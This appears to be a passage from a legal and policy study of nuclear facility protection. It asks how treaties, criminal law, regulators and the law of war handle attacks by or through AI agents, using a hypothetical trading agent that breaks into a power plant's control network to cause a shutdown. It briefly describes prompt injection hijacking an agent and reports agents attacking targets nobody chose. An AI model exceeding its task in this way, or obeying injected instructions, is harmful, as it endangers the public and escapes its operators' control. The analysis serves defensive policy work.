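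A supervisor at the trading firm might notice that the agent is inside Estmere's control network, understand what will happen if the pumps stop, and go home without switching the agent off. She may well have the knowledge that the reckless trader lacks, but she has not done anything. Both offences require an act, and most legal systems punish a failure to act only if the person had a duty to intervene.

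The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found a basis for such a duty in *R v Miller* (1983). A squatter had fallen asleep with a lit cigarette, woken to find his mattress on fire, and moved to another room. The court held that because he had started the fire, even by accident, he had to do something about it. A court that followed this reasoning might convict a supervisor who had launched the agent herself, but it would have less reason to convict a colleague who just happened to be on duty.

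International criminal law has a separate doctrine that holds military commanders and other superiors responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) examines whether this and other established forms of guilt suit people who program or deploy AI. But the doctrine is part of the law on genocide, war crimes and similar offences, and neither nuclear convention contains it. It would also not cover many supervisors who respond slowly, because they may not understand what they are seeing, as OpenAI's security staff did not at first during the Hugging Face break-in.

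A stranger can also direct someone else's agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads and follows as if they came from its user. A stranger who used this method to turn the trading firm's agent against Estmere would have carried out a delegated attack with somebody else's equipment, and both conventions would apply to them just as they apply to the man with the grudge. The trader would be in much the same position as someone whose car was stolen and used in a crime.

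A stranger who hijacks an AI agent may be very hard to find, and a guilty owner can invent one. In 2003 an English jury acquitted a teenager accused of a computer attack on the Port of Houston. He had argued that hackers took over his machine with a malicious program, although the prosecution's expert had found no trace of it. A defendant with an AI agent could also claim that the agent launched the attack without anyone's instruction.

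### Jurisdiction and extradition

In an attack on Estmere, the trading firm might be across the border, its agent on servers in a third country and the developer in a fourth. The conventions deal fairly well with cases that span several countries, as long as there is an offender.

The IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* requires each party to give its courts jurisdiction over offences on its territory, on its ships and aircraft, and by its own nationals. Each party must also be able to try a suspect who is merely present in the country, if it does not extradite him. The 2005 Amendment left these rules largely unchanged. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has nearly the same rules, but a state may also claim jurisdiction in other cases, for example when the victims are its nationals or when the offender tries to coerce that state.

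A state that finds a suspect on its territory must then extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". Nilsson calls this principle *aut dedere aut judicare*. The prosecutors decide as they would for any other grave crime, and may decide against a trial if they find the evidence too weak. But a suspect cannot avoid extradition just by arguing that his crime was political. If the man with the grudge fled to another state that had joined the treaties, that state would have to extradite him or consider prosecuting him.

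The treaties leave gaps even when the attacker is human. States that joined the original Convention but have not accepted the Amendment are not bound by its offence against nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention fills part of this gap, but only for its parties. Most of it also does not apply to a purely domestic case, in which the suspect and victims are nationals of the state where the attack took place, the suspect is found there, and no other state has a basis for jurisdiction.

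The conventions' enforcement procedures would not apply to the careless trader. They would not prevent his own country from prosecuting him under its laws on endangerment or manslaughter, if those laws cover what he did. But Estmere would have to request his extradition under some other agreement, and many extradition agreements apply only to acts that are crimes in both countries. The international conventions on cybercrime would probably not help, because their offences of unauthorised access also require intention.

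Access to evidence held abroad also depends on whether a person committed an offence. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention obliges its parties to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance" with investigations of the offences it defines. In the first days after an attack, the police could reasonably suspect a human offender and ask other states for server records on that basis. If they then found signs in the records that nobody had ordered the attack, the treaty basis for further requests would weaken. Yet investigators would most need the developer's help at that point, to find out what the agent had done and whether other copies were still running.

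### The dispute over a responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for two decades about whether machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Krook credits Andreas Matthias with introducing the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Matthias reasoned that manufacturers answer for defects in their products because they have control over those products, and that they lose this control if a machine behaves in ways they cannot foresee. Society would then have to ban the machine or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

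Krook applies the argument to AI agents. Neither the user nor the developer can predict how an agent will carry out a request, and the agent is incapable of guilt. An agent's behaviour may result from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, messages from other agents and whatever it found on the internet, so that no single contribution looks like the cause. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) predicts that blame will become harder to assign to a user, owner or programmer as agents become more autonomous.

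In some cases there may be no user left to consider. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that keeps operating after its owner dies, and others whose owners hide behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks.

The traditional answer is that a machine is an instrument and its operator is responsible. Defenders of this view can point out that somebody gave the agent its goal, network access and computing power, and decided how closely to watch it. *Operational Agency* (2026) tries to preserve such a link with a new legal fiction for tracing culpability through an AI system to the people responsible.

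A firm that now gives a capable agent wide internet access and a profit target cannot easily claim that an intrusion was unforeseeable, because OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have all published accounts of agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen. These accounts would help a prosecutor prove negligence (usually a failure to take reasonable care) and perhaps recklessness. They would not prove that the firm knew a radiological disaster was likely, since none of those agents came close to causing one.

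For Estmere, then, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. People are to blame for releasing the agent, but neither nuclear convention punishes carelessness. From four hypothetical cases, Coco concludes that existing law can deal with some international crimes involving AI, but that the mental element or control is hard to prove when a system is highly autonomous or unpredictable. According to the American Society of International Law, the ICC prosecutors recognise in their final policy that they need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility.

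### Proposals to close the gap

Krook proposes different standards for different people. Anyone who deliberately gets round a model's safeguards would commit an offence based on intention. Users and the people whom AI agents hire would face strict liability for commonly known risks, so a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty state of mind. Developers would face strict liability for harm to the public and for systemic risks, and would also have corporate governance duties.

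Many countries punish careless driving, and some punish companies that pollute a river without meaning to. Running a powerful agent on the open internet could reasonably be punished on the same basis. But it would be odd to add such an offence to treaties on nuclear terrorism, which require penalties that reflect the gravity of the crimes. States might hesitate to extradite a negligent trader under a treaty designed for people who want to spread radioactivity. A lesser offence in national law would fit his conduct better, though governments would then need a separate agreement on how to cooperate over it.

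Prosecutors could also charge the company. *Operational Agency* cites the case of an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the safety driver instead. American law can convict a company, but generally by attributing an employee's guilt to it. If no employee had the necessary intent, there may be no guilt to attribute. Prosecutors may then charge whoever was closest to the machine, even if that person had little real control over it.

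Some countries have laws that avoid this problem. Under a British law of 2007, a court can convict a company of manslaughter because its senior managers organised its activities with gross disregard for safety, without convicting any of them personally. A similar offence for AI agents could apply to the trading firm. But the British law applies only when somebody dies, and an attack on Estmere could disable a cooling system and shut the plant for a year without injuring anyone.

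The most radical proposals change the status of the AI itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* argues that societies could give agents some of the obligations of a person, partly to deal with agents that have no identifiable owner. The Max Planck Institute proposes a new category of actor between persons and things. Krook considers holding agents criminally responsible and finds it impractical. One reason, given in *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that an agent can copy itself across a network, so punishing one copy does not stop another from committing the same crime. An agent that held money or insurance could at least compensate its victims. This may be a good reason to require a fund, but it doesn't establish that the agent was guilty.

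### What an offence could achieve

A criminal offence aimed at the agent itself would accomplish very little. The threat of prison would not deter it, and whoever controls the server can switch it off without waiting for a verdict. People who favour new offences generally reply that they want to influence the firm running the agent. A firm that might face prosecution has a reason to restrict its agent's access to outside networks, keep records of what it does, and have someone on duty who can stop it.

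Making it a crime to carelessly release an agent would also give investigators powers they need before they know who is responsible. If all the countries concerned had this offence, the police could seize records and request help abroad without first showing that a person had ordered the attack. This seems a stronger argument for the offence than deterrence, because it may be impossible to tell at first whether anyone ordered the attack.

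Neither benefit is certain. An owner who is anonymous or dead will not respond to the threat of prosecution, and careless people often have not thought about the consequences. An offence limited to nuclear facilities would have even less effect on them. The trader had never heard of Estmere. He did wrong by letting an agent loose on other people's networks, and the wrong would have been the same if it had broken into a hospital.

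## What states must protect nuclear facilities against

The trader whose agent attacked Estmere may have committed no offence under the nuclear conventions, but Estmere's regulator must still keep such agents away from the cooling system. Protection does not depend on finding a culprit. In 2014 somebody inside Belgium's Doel 4 power plant wrecked the turbine by draining its oil, and investigators never identified the person. Belgium still expanded surveillance and required staff to work in twos or threes in more situations, according to *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

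A regulator has to work out what could happen to the plant and how to prevent it, and can leave guilt to the courts. The lack of a human attacker should therefore matter less to a regulator than it does in a criminal trial. It still causes some difficulty, because the regulators' guidance was written with human attackers in mind.

### From threat assessment to exercises

Article 2A of the amended Convention requires each party to maintain "an appropriate physical protection regime" that protects nuclear facilities against sabotage and limits the radiological consequences if sabotage succeeds. Twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L, set out how to do this. The first five allocate responsibilities, and the rest describe the parts of a national system.

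A government starts with a threat assessment. Officials use intelligence, police reports and public information to describe who might attack, why, and with what capabilities. From this they usually derive a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a facility's protection must defeat. Governments keep the details secret, but NTI proposes a minimum for power plants that consists of a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders in more than one team, cooperation between the insider and the outsiders, and evolving threats such as cyberattacks and drones.

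Principle H requires a graded approach, with stricter protection where an attack could do more harm. For theft, the grade depends on the material. Two kilograms of fresh plutonium belong in the highest category, and Estmere's fresh fuel belongs in the lowest. For sabotage, the government decides what radiological consequences would be unacceptable, and the operator gives extra protection to the "vital areas" where an attacker could cause them. Estmere's pump rooms therefore need some of the strictest protection on the site, even though they contain little worth stealing. IAEA guidance grades computers in a similar way, so the systems that shut down the reactor need much stronger protection than the payroll system.

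The operator has the main responsibility for carrying out these measures (Principle E). Much of physical protection consists of detecting an intruder with sensors and slowing him with walls and doors so that guards can reach him before he finishes. If he needs twelve minutes to get from the first alarm to the pumps and the guards need eight, the guards should get there first. Principle I, defence in depth, requires several layers of protection, so that the failure of one is not enough for an attack to succeed.

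Under Principle C, the state must inspect facilities and have effective sanctions for operators that break the rules. Principle K requires contingency plans, which operators and authorities have to practise. In a force-on-force exercise, trained staff play the attackers from the design basis threat and try to get past the real guards.

### How the principles apply to AI

Case Lackner and Zarka rely most on Principle G, under which protection should be based on the state's current evaluation of the threat. They apply Principle H to AI systems that a plant installs itself. If sabotage of such a system could cause an unacceptable release of radioactive material, the operator has to protect it accordingly. Principle L requires states to keep information confidential if its disclosure could compromise a plant's protection. AI may widen that category, because a model can draw conclusions from large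 amounts of routine data that previously looked harmless, such as purchasing records.

Nilsson also relies on Principle G, along with defence in depth and Principle J, which requires quality assurance for everything important to physical protection. For software, quality assurance would include checking that nobody has secretly altered it. She also points out that a threat assessment depends on accurate information. Attackers could use AI to produce false reports, and a government that believed them might prepare for the wrong attack.

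This reading is convincing for AI-assisted and delegated attacks. The principles don't mention rifles or explosives either, but plants are still expected to guard against them. The weakness is that Principle G depends on each government's judgment. Case Lackner and Zarka write that it covers AI-enhanced capabilities if the state evaluates them as part of the threat. A government that has not reviewed the question for ten years can hardly call its evaluation current, but one that decided last year that AI makes no difference would be hard to fault under the treaty, even if its neighbour had reached the opposite conclusion.

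### An attacker that is not a person

Nearly all the definitions in a draft glossary of the IAEA's guidance (IAEA, 2020) assume human attackers. An adversary is "any individual" who carries out or attempts a malicious act, and an insider is an individual with authorised access. The IAEA also defines a threat as a person or group, and a threat assessment describes motivation, intentions and capabilities. An official who followed these definitions literally could not include an AI agent acting alone in a threat assessment.

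The treaty duty is broader than these definitions. States must protect facilities against sabotage, which the amended Convention defines to include "any deliberate act" that could endanger people through radiation. The definition doesn't specify who or what performs the act. Estmere's trading agent worked out that a shutdown would raise prices and then took steps to cause one, which people would call deliberate if a human trader had done it. Although the danger to the public was a side effect, the definition requires only that the act be deliberate.

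The 2005 definition of sabotage as a "deliberate act" seems to cover attacks by autonomous AI, though a sceptic could reply that software cannot deliberate and that the negotiators were thinking of people. The IAEA's recommendations use the same definition and describe it as technical rather than criminal, so it need not include the mental element that a court would look for. A regulator can act without settling the question, because the plant needs protection against a human who would try the same thing.

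The IAEA's glossary also notes that the agency's recommendations use "threat" in ways that do not fit the formal definition. Under the glossary, states may count unintentional acts among the unauthorised acts that have implications for nuclear security. The duty to protect therefore still covers a self-initiated attack, even though such an attack does not meet the definition of a threat. The IAEA could fix the definition without amending the treaty, by adding autonomous systems and dropping the motive requirement for them.

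The classification could matter more for warnings between governments. Under Article 5 of the amended Convention, a state that knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another country must decide how to inform that country as soon as possible. If an AI developer tells its own government that an agent has broken into one of Estmere's suppliers, whether that government has a treaty duty to pass on the warning may depend on whether an agent can commit sabotage. The question matters less once a radioactive release threatens other countries because, as Nilsson explains, the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents applies whatever the cause.

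### What Estmere's regulator would change

Suppose the regulator adds a self-directed agent to Estmere's design basis threat. Officials normally use motive to decide which groups to worry about and to predict whether attackers would risk their lives or settle for a ransom. For the trading agent, they would instead have to ask which ordinary goals, such as electricity trading, could lead an agent to a power plant, and which of the plant's systems it could reach. Spies and informers would help little, so the regulator would depend more on tests of AI models and on developers' reports of incidents.

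An AI agent's capability may be easier to assess than a person's, because the regulator can run the model and observe it. According to the glossary, analysts can rarely calculate the likelihood of an attack, since it depends on human decisions. Researchers can run an agent many times and count how often it goes beyond its task, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its simulated networks. But the count applies only to the models and task tested, and gives almost no indication of how often an agent might appear at Estmere.

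Safety engineers already design plants to cope with assumed events, such as a pump stopping or the site losing power, without asking about motive. The glossary compares a security threat to one of these events. Estmere's regulator could similarly assume that an agent has taken over the office network and require the operator to show that no radioactive release would follow. Case Lackner and Zarka recommend much the same approach, which is already good practice in cybersecurity.

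The safety method needs correcting, though, because engineers often treat the simultaneous failure of two separate systems as very unlikely. An agent searching for a way to shut down the plant may disable both on purpose, so probabilities calculated from ordinary breakdowns would be too low. The regulator would have to disregard motive, as safety engineers do, but also assume that the opponent adapts, as security officers do.

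Several of the operator's measures would also change. Armed guards do not deter software, and background checks cannot screen an AI maintenance assistant that has legitimate access to the plant's data. The operator would instead have to limit what the assistant can reach and have a person approve any changes it proposes. Because an agent may move through a network faster than staff can respond, isolating the control network works better than trying to delay the intruder. Some plants isolate it with one-way gateways, devices that let readings leave the control network but physically prevent commands from entering.

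Inspectors would then look for ways around the gateway, such as a contractor's laptop or a sensor with its own wireless connection. VCDNP's *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025) describes an October 2025 workshop where experts considered how staff or attackers might bring connected devices into a plant, by accident or on purpose.

The contingency plan would need contact details for cloud companies and AI developers, since they may be the only ones able to stop the agent. Planners should also assume that other copies of the agent are running elsewhere. The operator could run an exercise in which a supervised agent attacks a replica of the plant's network.

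Many protections would stay the same, including the backup pumps, the containment building and the staff who can open valves by hand. A terrorist could also use the same AI agent, so a plant that is ready for a well-equipped attack delegated to an AI has most of what it needs against an autonomous one. The main difference is that the regulator could no longer dismiss the danger on the grounds that no group in the country wants to attack a nuclear plant. The existing treaty allows all of these changes, which weakens the argument for a dedicated provision on protection, at least in countries with a competent regulator.

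### The cybersecurity precedent

In January 2003 the Slammer computer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours while the reactor was shut down for other reasons. The worm spread by itself to any vulnerable machine it could find, and there is no sign that its author was targeting the plant. Case Lackner and Zarka mention Davis-Besse as one of at least four significant cyberattacks at nuclear facilities since 2003.

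Two years later, diplomats adopted the Amendment without any specific requirement for computer security. National regulators and the IAEA dealt with the subject instead. The United States added cyberattacks to its design basis threat in 2007 and in 2009 required nuclear power plants to protect their digital systems. The plants had largely implemented that rule by the end of 2017.

The fifth revision of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's main recommendations on physical protection, followed in 2011. It was the first to recommend protecting digital systems used for physical protection, safety and the accounting of nuclear material, as Bunn, Holgate and colleagues point out in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*. The agency also published a technical guide to computer security at nuclear facilities that year. In 2021 it published a new version of that guide and a more general one.

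The IAEA took eight years after Davis-Besse to make its first recommendation and another ten to complete its main guides. The Amendment took almost eleven years just to enter into force. The IAEA's informal guidance gave regulators shared terms and methods without reopening the treaty, but it did not give them a binding common minimum. Some countries moved well ahead of the IAEA.

*Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Case Lackner, 2025) found that the 2011 recommendations mention a "cyber attack" in only two paragraphs and never use the term "computer security". Case Lackner wants references throughout the text but opposes a separate section, which might make computer security look optional. The same objection applies to a treaty clause on AI, since governments might treat AI as a specialist topic and leave the rest of their protection unchanged. However, her count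 also shows that a subject can receive very little attention when drafters rely on general wording.

Cybersecurity is an imperfect precedent for attacks that an AI initiates itself, because governments were adding a new method to the capabilities of people they already worried about. The IAEA's definition of a cyber-attack still requires an "intention" to steal, alter or destroy something, or to prevent access to it. The Davis-Besse incident fits that definition poorly, but the remedy, closing the contractor's connection and separating the networks, was much the same as for a targeted attack. The precedent therefore supports general wording for the plant's defences, but it doesn't show that officials will think of an attacker with no human behind it.

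### Rewriting the guidance

INFCIRC/225 was still being revised in February 2026, according to NTI. The IAEA began asking member states in 2019 whether its four top security documents needed updating. The states decided in 2024 that updates were needed, and national experts began meeting on the new texts in early 2025. According to Case Lackner, a new edition of INFCIRC/225 has appeared about every ten years on average, and every member state has to agree to the changes.

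She advises against listing particular technologies, because nobody can predict which will matter most in five or ten years and the new edition has to remain usable for at least ten. She suggests instead that states should consider attacks "involving new and emerging technologies, digital and otherwise", with the details left to lower-level guides that the IAEA can update more often. She also prefers a small number of changes, because governments take longer to adopt ambitious ones and might still be adopting them when the next revision arrives.

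NTI wants states to do more. It proposes that they analyse threats continuously, pass what they learn to operators promptly and check how the operators respond. Its minimum design basis threat would include "plausible but not yet demonstrated capabilities and tactics", which could cover an AI agent that attacks a plant on its own initiative. NTI also proposes including tactics that adversaries have demonstrated in the country or nearby. This suits armed groups better than software, because an agent that broke into an American company in July could break into a European one in August.

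Either text would probably be general enough to cover AI. Neither would change the definition of a threat as a person, though changing that may be more useful for addressing attacks that an AI initiates itself. Each government would then have to revise its own threat assessment and rules, which is the slower step. Case Lackner and Zarka doubt that national threat assessments can keep pace with AI on their usual cycle. They suggest that the IAEA and others publish informal information in the meantime, and that a standing working group could provide continuous guidance. The IAEA was already holding technical meetings on AI and drafting informational documents in early 2025.

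Regulators discussed the same difficulty at a workshop on AI and nuclear cybersecurity in Vienna on 24 and 25 June 2026. VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that participants feared that regulators were lagging behind AI developers and that nuclear security professionals were falling behind their adversaries in using AI. Small groups discussed how regulators could address AI through rules that do not depend on a particular technology, and how to give operators useful guidance without necessarily writing prescriptive rules for AI.

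A technology-agnostic rule might require that no intruder on the office network, human or AI, be able to affect reactor cooling. Regulators would not have to redraft it whenever a new model appears, and it would cover an attack that an AI started on its own, without any argument about motive. But inspectors would still need to know what current AI agents can do to judge whether a plant complies, so general rules increase the need for expert staff. Case Lackner and Zarka note that AI specialists are scarce and in demand in many other industries.

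### Who checks, and who has not joined

States must apply the Fundamental Principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Nilsson considers this flexibility useful because countries differ in their facilities and the threats they face. A country with one small research reactor does not need the same system as a country with fifty power plants. But a government could also cite the phrase to avoid the expense of hiring people who understand AI. The phrase does not qualify the basic duty to have an appropriate protection regime, although states also have wide discretion over what is "appropriate".

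Nobody outside the country can verify compliance. The IAEA's inspectors check for diversion to weapons, but the agency provides nuclear security services only when a state requests them. The amended Convention also allows governments to withhold information if sharing it would endanger their security or the protection of their facilities. This secrecy is sensible, because attackers could use a published design basis threat to work out how much force they needed. But it also means the country across the border from Estmere may never learn whether the plant's defences take account of AI agents.

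A state can invite foreign experts to review its system through the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service. The service has carried out more than 100 missions since 1996, but NTI found that only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested one in the past five years. NTI and Case Lackner both want the revised recommendations to encourage such reviews, which would remain voluntary.

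The recommendations in INFCIRC/225 are not binding by themselves. Case Lackner reports that many regulators have in effect told people in her profession that they follow the document's spirit rather than every word, and that this is particularly common in countries with advanced nuclear programmes. The recommendations can gain legal force through some national regulations and agreements between countries that refer to them. A few agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions. Others name a particular edition, so a new paragraph on emerging technologies would not automatically apply under those agreements.

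The 27 parties to the Convention that had not accepted the Amendment by July 2025 do not have this treaty duty. Their binding duty to protect material covers only international transport. If Estmere were in one of those countries, Principle G and the other principles would not bind its government, however broadly lawyers interpreted them. Persuading these states to accept the Amendment would do more to protect their plants than adding a clause on AI, which would not bind them either unless they accepted it.

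### What Resolution 1540 adds

Security Council Resolution 1540 partly fills this gap by requiring every UN member to maintain "appropriate effective" physical protection for weapons-related materials. A government that has joined neither nuclear convention therefore still has a legal duty to guard its nuclear material. Like Principle G, this duty applies whatever technology the attacker uses. In 2016 the Council also called on states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when carrying out the resolution.

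Resolution 1540 is also one of the few texts in this area that mention unmanned systems. It requires states to control the "means of delivery" of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, defined as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver them and are specially designed to do so. An autonomous drone built to spread a chemical weapon would qualify. An ordinary commercial drone carrying explosives to Estmere would not, because it is neither designed for such weapons nor carrying one. An agent that switches off the pumps through a computer network would not qualify either, because it delivers no weapon.

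The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity" acting without the lawful authority of a state. The Council presumably meant "entity" to cover organisations, although the word might look broad enough to include an AI agent. The trading firm is an entity under either reading, but it was not seeking a weapon.

A Security Council committee reviews states' reports and helps arrange assistance, but does not inspect nuclear plants. Each government decides what protection is appropriate, much as under the amended Convention. The resolution is mainly about weapons, so it creates a clear duty to secure plutonium but only a weak one to protect a reactor's cooling system from an AI agent.

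## Attacks by states, in war and in peace

Estmere's operator has guards and isolated networks to keep out criminals and stray AI agents, but nobody expects it to defend against an air force. American regulations expressly excuse plant operators from defending against an attack by an enemy state. If the neighbouring country sent autonomous drones over the border, most of the law on offenders and on plant protection would not apply to the attack.

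### What the two conventions exclude

Article 2 of the amended Convention and Article 4 of the Nuclear Terrorism Convention contain almost the same clause. It excludes what armed forces do during an armed conflict, which international humanitarian law governs. It also excludes what a state's military forces do "in the exercise of their official duties", including in peacetime, provided that other rules of international law govern it. A pilot who bombs Estmere on orders therefore commits no offence under either convention, and neither requires a state to extradite him.

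*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) explains that hostilities between two states are enough to start an armed conflict, even if one of them denies being at war. The drone attack would normally make the law of war apply at once. Lawyers disagree about whether a cyberattack that causes no physical damage could do the same.

The exclusion depends on who attacks, not on the weapon, so it applies equally to an autonomous drone and a piloted bomber. A civilian intelligence service is a harder case. Its officers usually don't belong to the "military forces", so if one of them releases an AI agent on Estmere's network in peacetime, the words "any person" in the Nuclear Terrorism Convention may include him. Other parties to the convention might then have to prosecute or extradite him if they caught him, although he would probably claim immunity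 as an official.

Neither convention makes the attacks it excludes lawful. Both leave open prosecution under other laws, and the amended Convention adds that nothing in it authorises force against peaceful nuclear facilities. But as Mayhew (2025) points out in *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, neither convention obliges states to refrain from attacking such facilities.

### Article 56 and its limits

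The main wartime rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations", even when they have become military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause "severe losses among the civilian population". The same test applies to military targets close to a plant, such as a missile battery beside Estmere's fence.

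An attack breaches Article 56 only if it might cause a release. Bombing Estmere's canteen would be unlawful for other reasons even if it didn't meet this test. Shelling the building that holds the backup generators could well meet it. The word "may" in the article sets a low threshold, though the negotiators didn't specify how likely a release has to be.

A plant loses this protection if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Mayhew considers the exception narrow, citing a 1987 commentary from the International Committee of the Red Cross on which an attacker could cut the power lines instead. That advice now looks poor, because cutting the lines leaves the plant's own cooling dependent on its diesel generators. In civil wars, a parallel rule in Additional Protocol II protects plants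 without exception.

Article 56 covers only nuclear plants that generate electricity, so it omits research reactors, enrichment plants and separate stores of used fuel, some of which hold a great deal of radioactive material. The general rules of war still protect all these facilities.

The Protocol has 174 parties, but Pakistan, the United States and Iran have signed without ratifying, and Israel and Türkiye have done neither, according to Christ (2025) in *Strengthening Guardrails Against Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*. India is also outside it. Britain and France joined but declared that they could not promise absolute protection to installations that help an enemy's war effort. Customary law, which binds states through their general practice, still requires states outside the Protocol to take "particular care" to avoid a release if they attack a nuclear plant. That rule is weaker because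 it doesn't prohibit the attack.

### An autonomous weapon near a reactor

Suppose the neighbouring state launches drones that search for air-defence radars and attack them without human approval. Estmere's host state has put a radar 300 metres from the plant.

Under the general rules, attackers may aim only at military objectives (distinction). They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage (proportionality), and they must take feasible precautions, including calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. People have to comply with these rules, because a drone has no legal duties. This is difficult because the commander decides before the drone has found a target, so she has to judge in advance every target it might select. The software may correctly identify a radar without factoring in the reactor behind it.

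She could program a boundary around Estmere that the drones must not cross, shorten their flight time, or keep a radio link so that somebody can recall them. If none of this is possible, she may have to use another weapon.

Targeting errors matter more near a nuclear plant than elsewhere. If trials show that the drone mistakes another object for a radar once in 200 attacks, a commander might accept that risk on an empty plain, but at Estmere the other object could be the generator building. Proportionality requires her to weigh the expected harm against the value of destroying the radar, and lawyers have no agreed method for doing this when the harm is a small chance of a very large release. Under Article 56, she has to decide only whether the attack may cause a release, and a known error rate makes that hard to rule out.

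Lawyers should examine an autonomous drone before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't a party but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Reviewers could approve the drone on condition that it not be used within, say, ten kilometres of a nuclear plant.

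Such reviews have weaknesses. Each government organises its own and need not publish the result, and reviewers consider the weapon's normal use, not every possible misuse. A software update can change how a drone behaves after it has been approved. An AI agent built for military hackers would be even harder to assess because its reach depends on which networks it finds, whereas a missile's blast radius is known. States are discussing additional limits on autonomous weapons in the LAWS talks, but the existing rules already apply to the commander and her drones.

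### Zaporizhzhia

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Protocol, so the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine is the clearest test of Article 56. Russian forces have controlled it since March 2022. According to Mayhew, shelling has threatened its electricity and cooling water, and drones damaged the containment structure of one reactor in April 2024. Another drone hit an IAEA vehicle that December. By early 2025 all the reactors had shut down, and no strike had caused a radioactive release.

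Several attacks in 2026 hit staff at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In July the IAEA called the reported killing of the plant's chief engineer an attack on the plant and its management, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA condemns reported killing of chief engineer at Zaporizhzhia NPP* (2026). On 18 August a drone exploded at a bus stop used by staff, causing 16 casualties, one of them fatal. Xinhua's *IAEA condemns attack targeting Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant staff* (2026) reports that the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, called on the military commanders responsible to stop. On 9 November two more drone strikes killed workers from the plant and from a nearby thermal power station, according to an IAEA statement reported by the state-supported Russian outlet Life.ru in *Гросси осудил атаки дронов, унёсшие жизни сотрудников ЗАЭС и Запорожской ТЭС* (2026).

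Article 56 fits attacks on plant workers poorly, because blowing up a bus stop does not release radioactivity. A plant that keeps losing experienced staff does become less safe, though. The workers' protection comes mainly from the principle of distinction, since civilians do not become lawful targets by working at a nuclear plant. Article 56 also does not prohibit an army from occupying a plant. Ukrinform's *IAEA adopts resolution calling on Russia to withdraw from Zaporizhzhia NPP* reports that the IAEA's General Conference, in which all members vote, has demanded that Russia's personnel leave the Zaporizhzhia plant, but the conference's resolutions do not bind states.

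In March 2022, Grossi tried to address what Article 56 omits by setting out "seven pillars" for nuclear safety and security in wartime. They include the plant's physical integrity, reliable outside power and staff who can work without undue pressure. The pillars rest on existing IAEA guidance and are not binding, but they cover the damage at Zaporizhzhia much better than Article 56 does.

### Iran and Barakah

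Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States dropped ground-penetrating bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and fired missiles at a site near Isfahan, according to *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025). World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'* reports that a strike also hit an unfinished reactor at Khondab, which contained no nuclear material. Iran told the IAEA that radiation had not risen outside the three sites the United States attacked.

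IFSH's *Legal Aspects of Attacks on Iranian Nuclear Facilities* explains that Article 56 didn't cover these sites because none of them generated electricity, and that neither attacker was a party to the Protocol anyway. Under the general rules, an enrichment plant can be a lawful target if it helps to produce weapons. IFSH argues that the attackers needed compelling evidence of this and that, without it, the sites counted as civilian.

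In the Security Council, governments argued mostly about whether Israel and the United States could lawfully use force at all. The UN Charter forbids force between states unless the Council authorises it or a state is defending itself or an ally against an armed attack. Galbraith recounts that Israel described the strikes as its last chance to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and that the United States claimed to be defending Israel. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or rejected the American case, and only Israel clearly supported it. In 1981 the Council had unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi reactor, as a "clear violation" of the Charter.

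Grossi could cite IAEA resolutions from 1985 and 1990, which describe any armed attack on nuclear facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes" as a violation of international law and of the principles of the UN Charter. That wording weakens the resolutions, because attackers who claim to be stopping a bomb will also deny that the facility is peaceful. In Iran's case, the agency's board had found on 12 June, the day before Israel attacked, that the country was breaking its inspection obligations.

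A larger American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, and the fighting came close to working power reactors. In March a projectile destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr, Iran's only operating nuclear power plant. Grossi responded that any attack at or near a nuclear power plant violates the seven pillars, according to World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*. On 4 April another projectile landed near the site, the fourth such incident within weeks. Iran told the IAEA that a fragment had killed a worker, according to the American Nuclear Society's *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*.

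Bushehr is the kind of plant that Article 56 names, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the Protocol. The attackers' clearest obligation towards the reactor, in addition to the general rules, was therefore the customary duty of particular care. At Zaporizhzhia both sides had accepted the article, but its wording did not cover many of the attacks.

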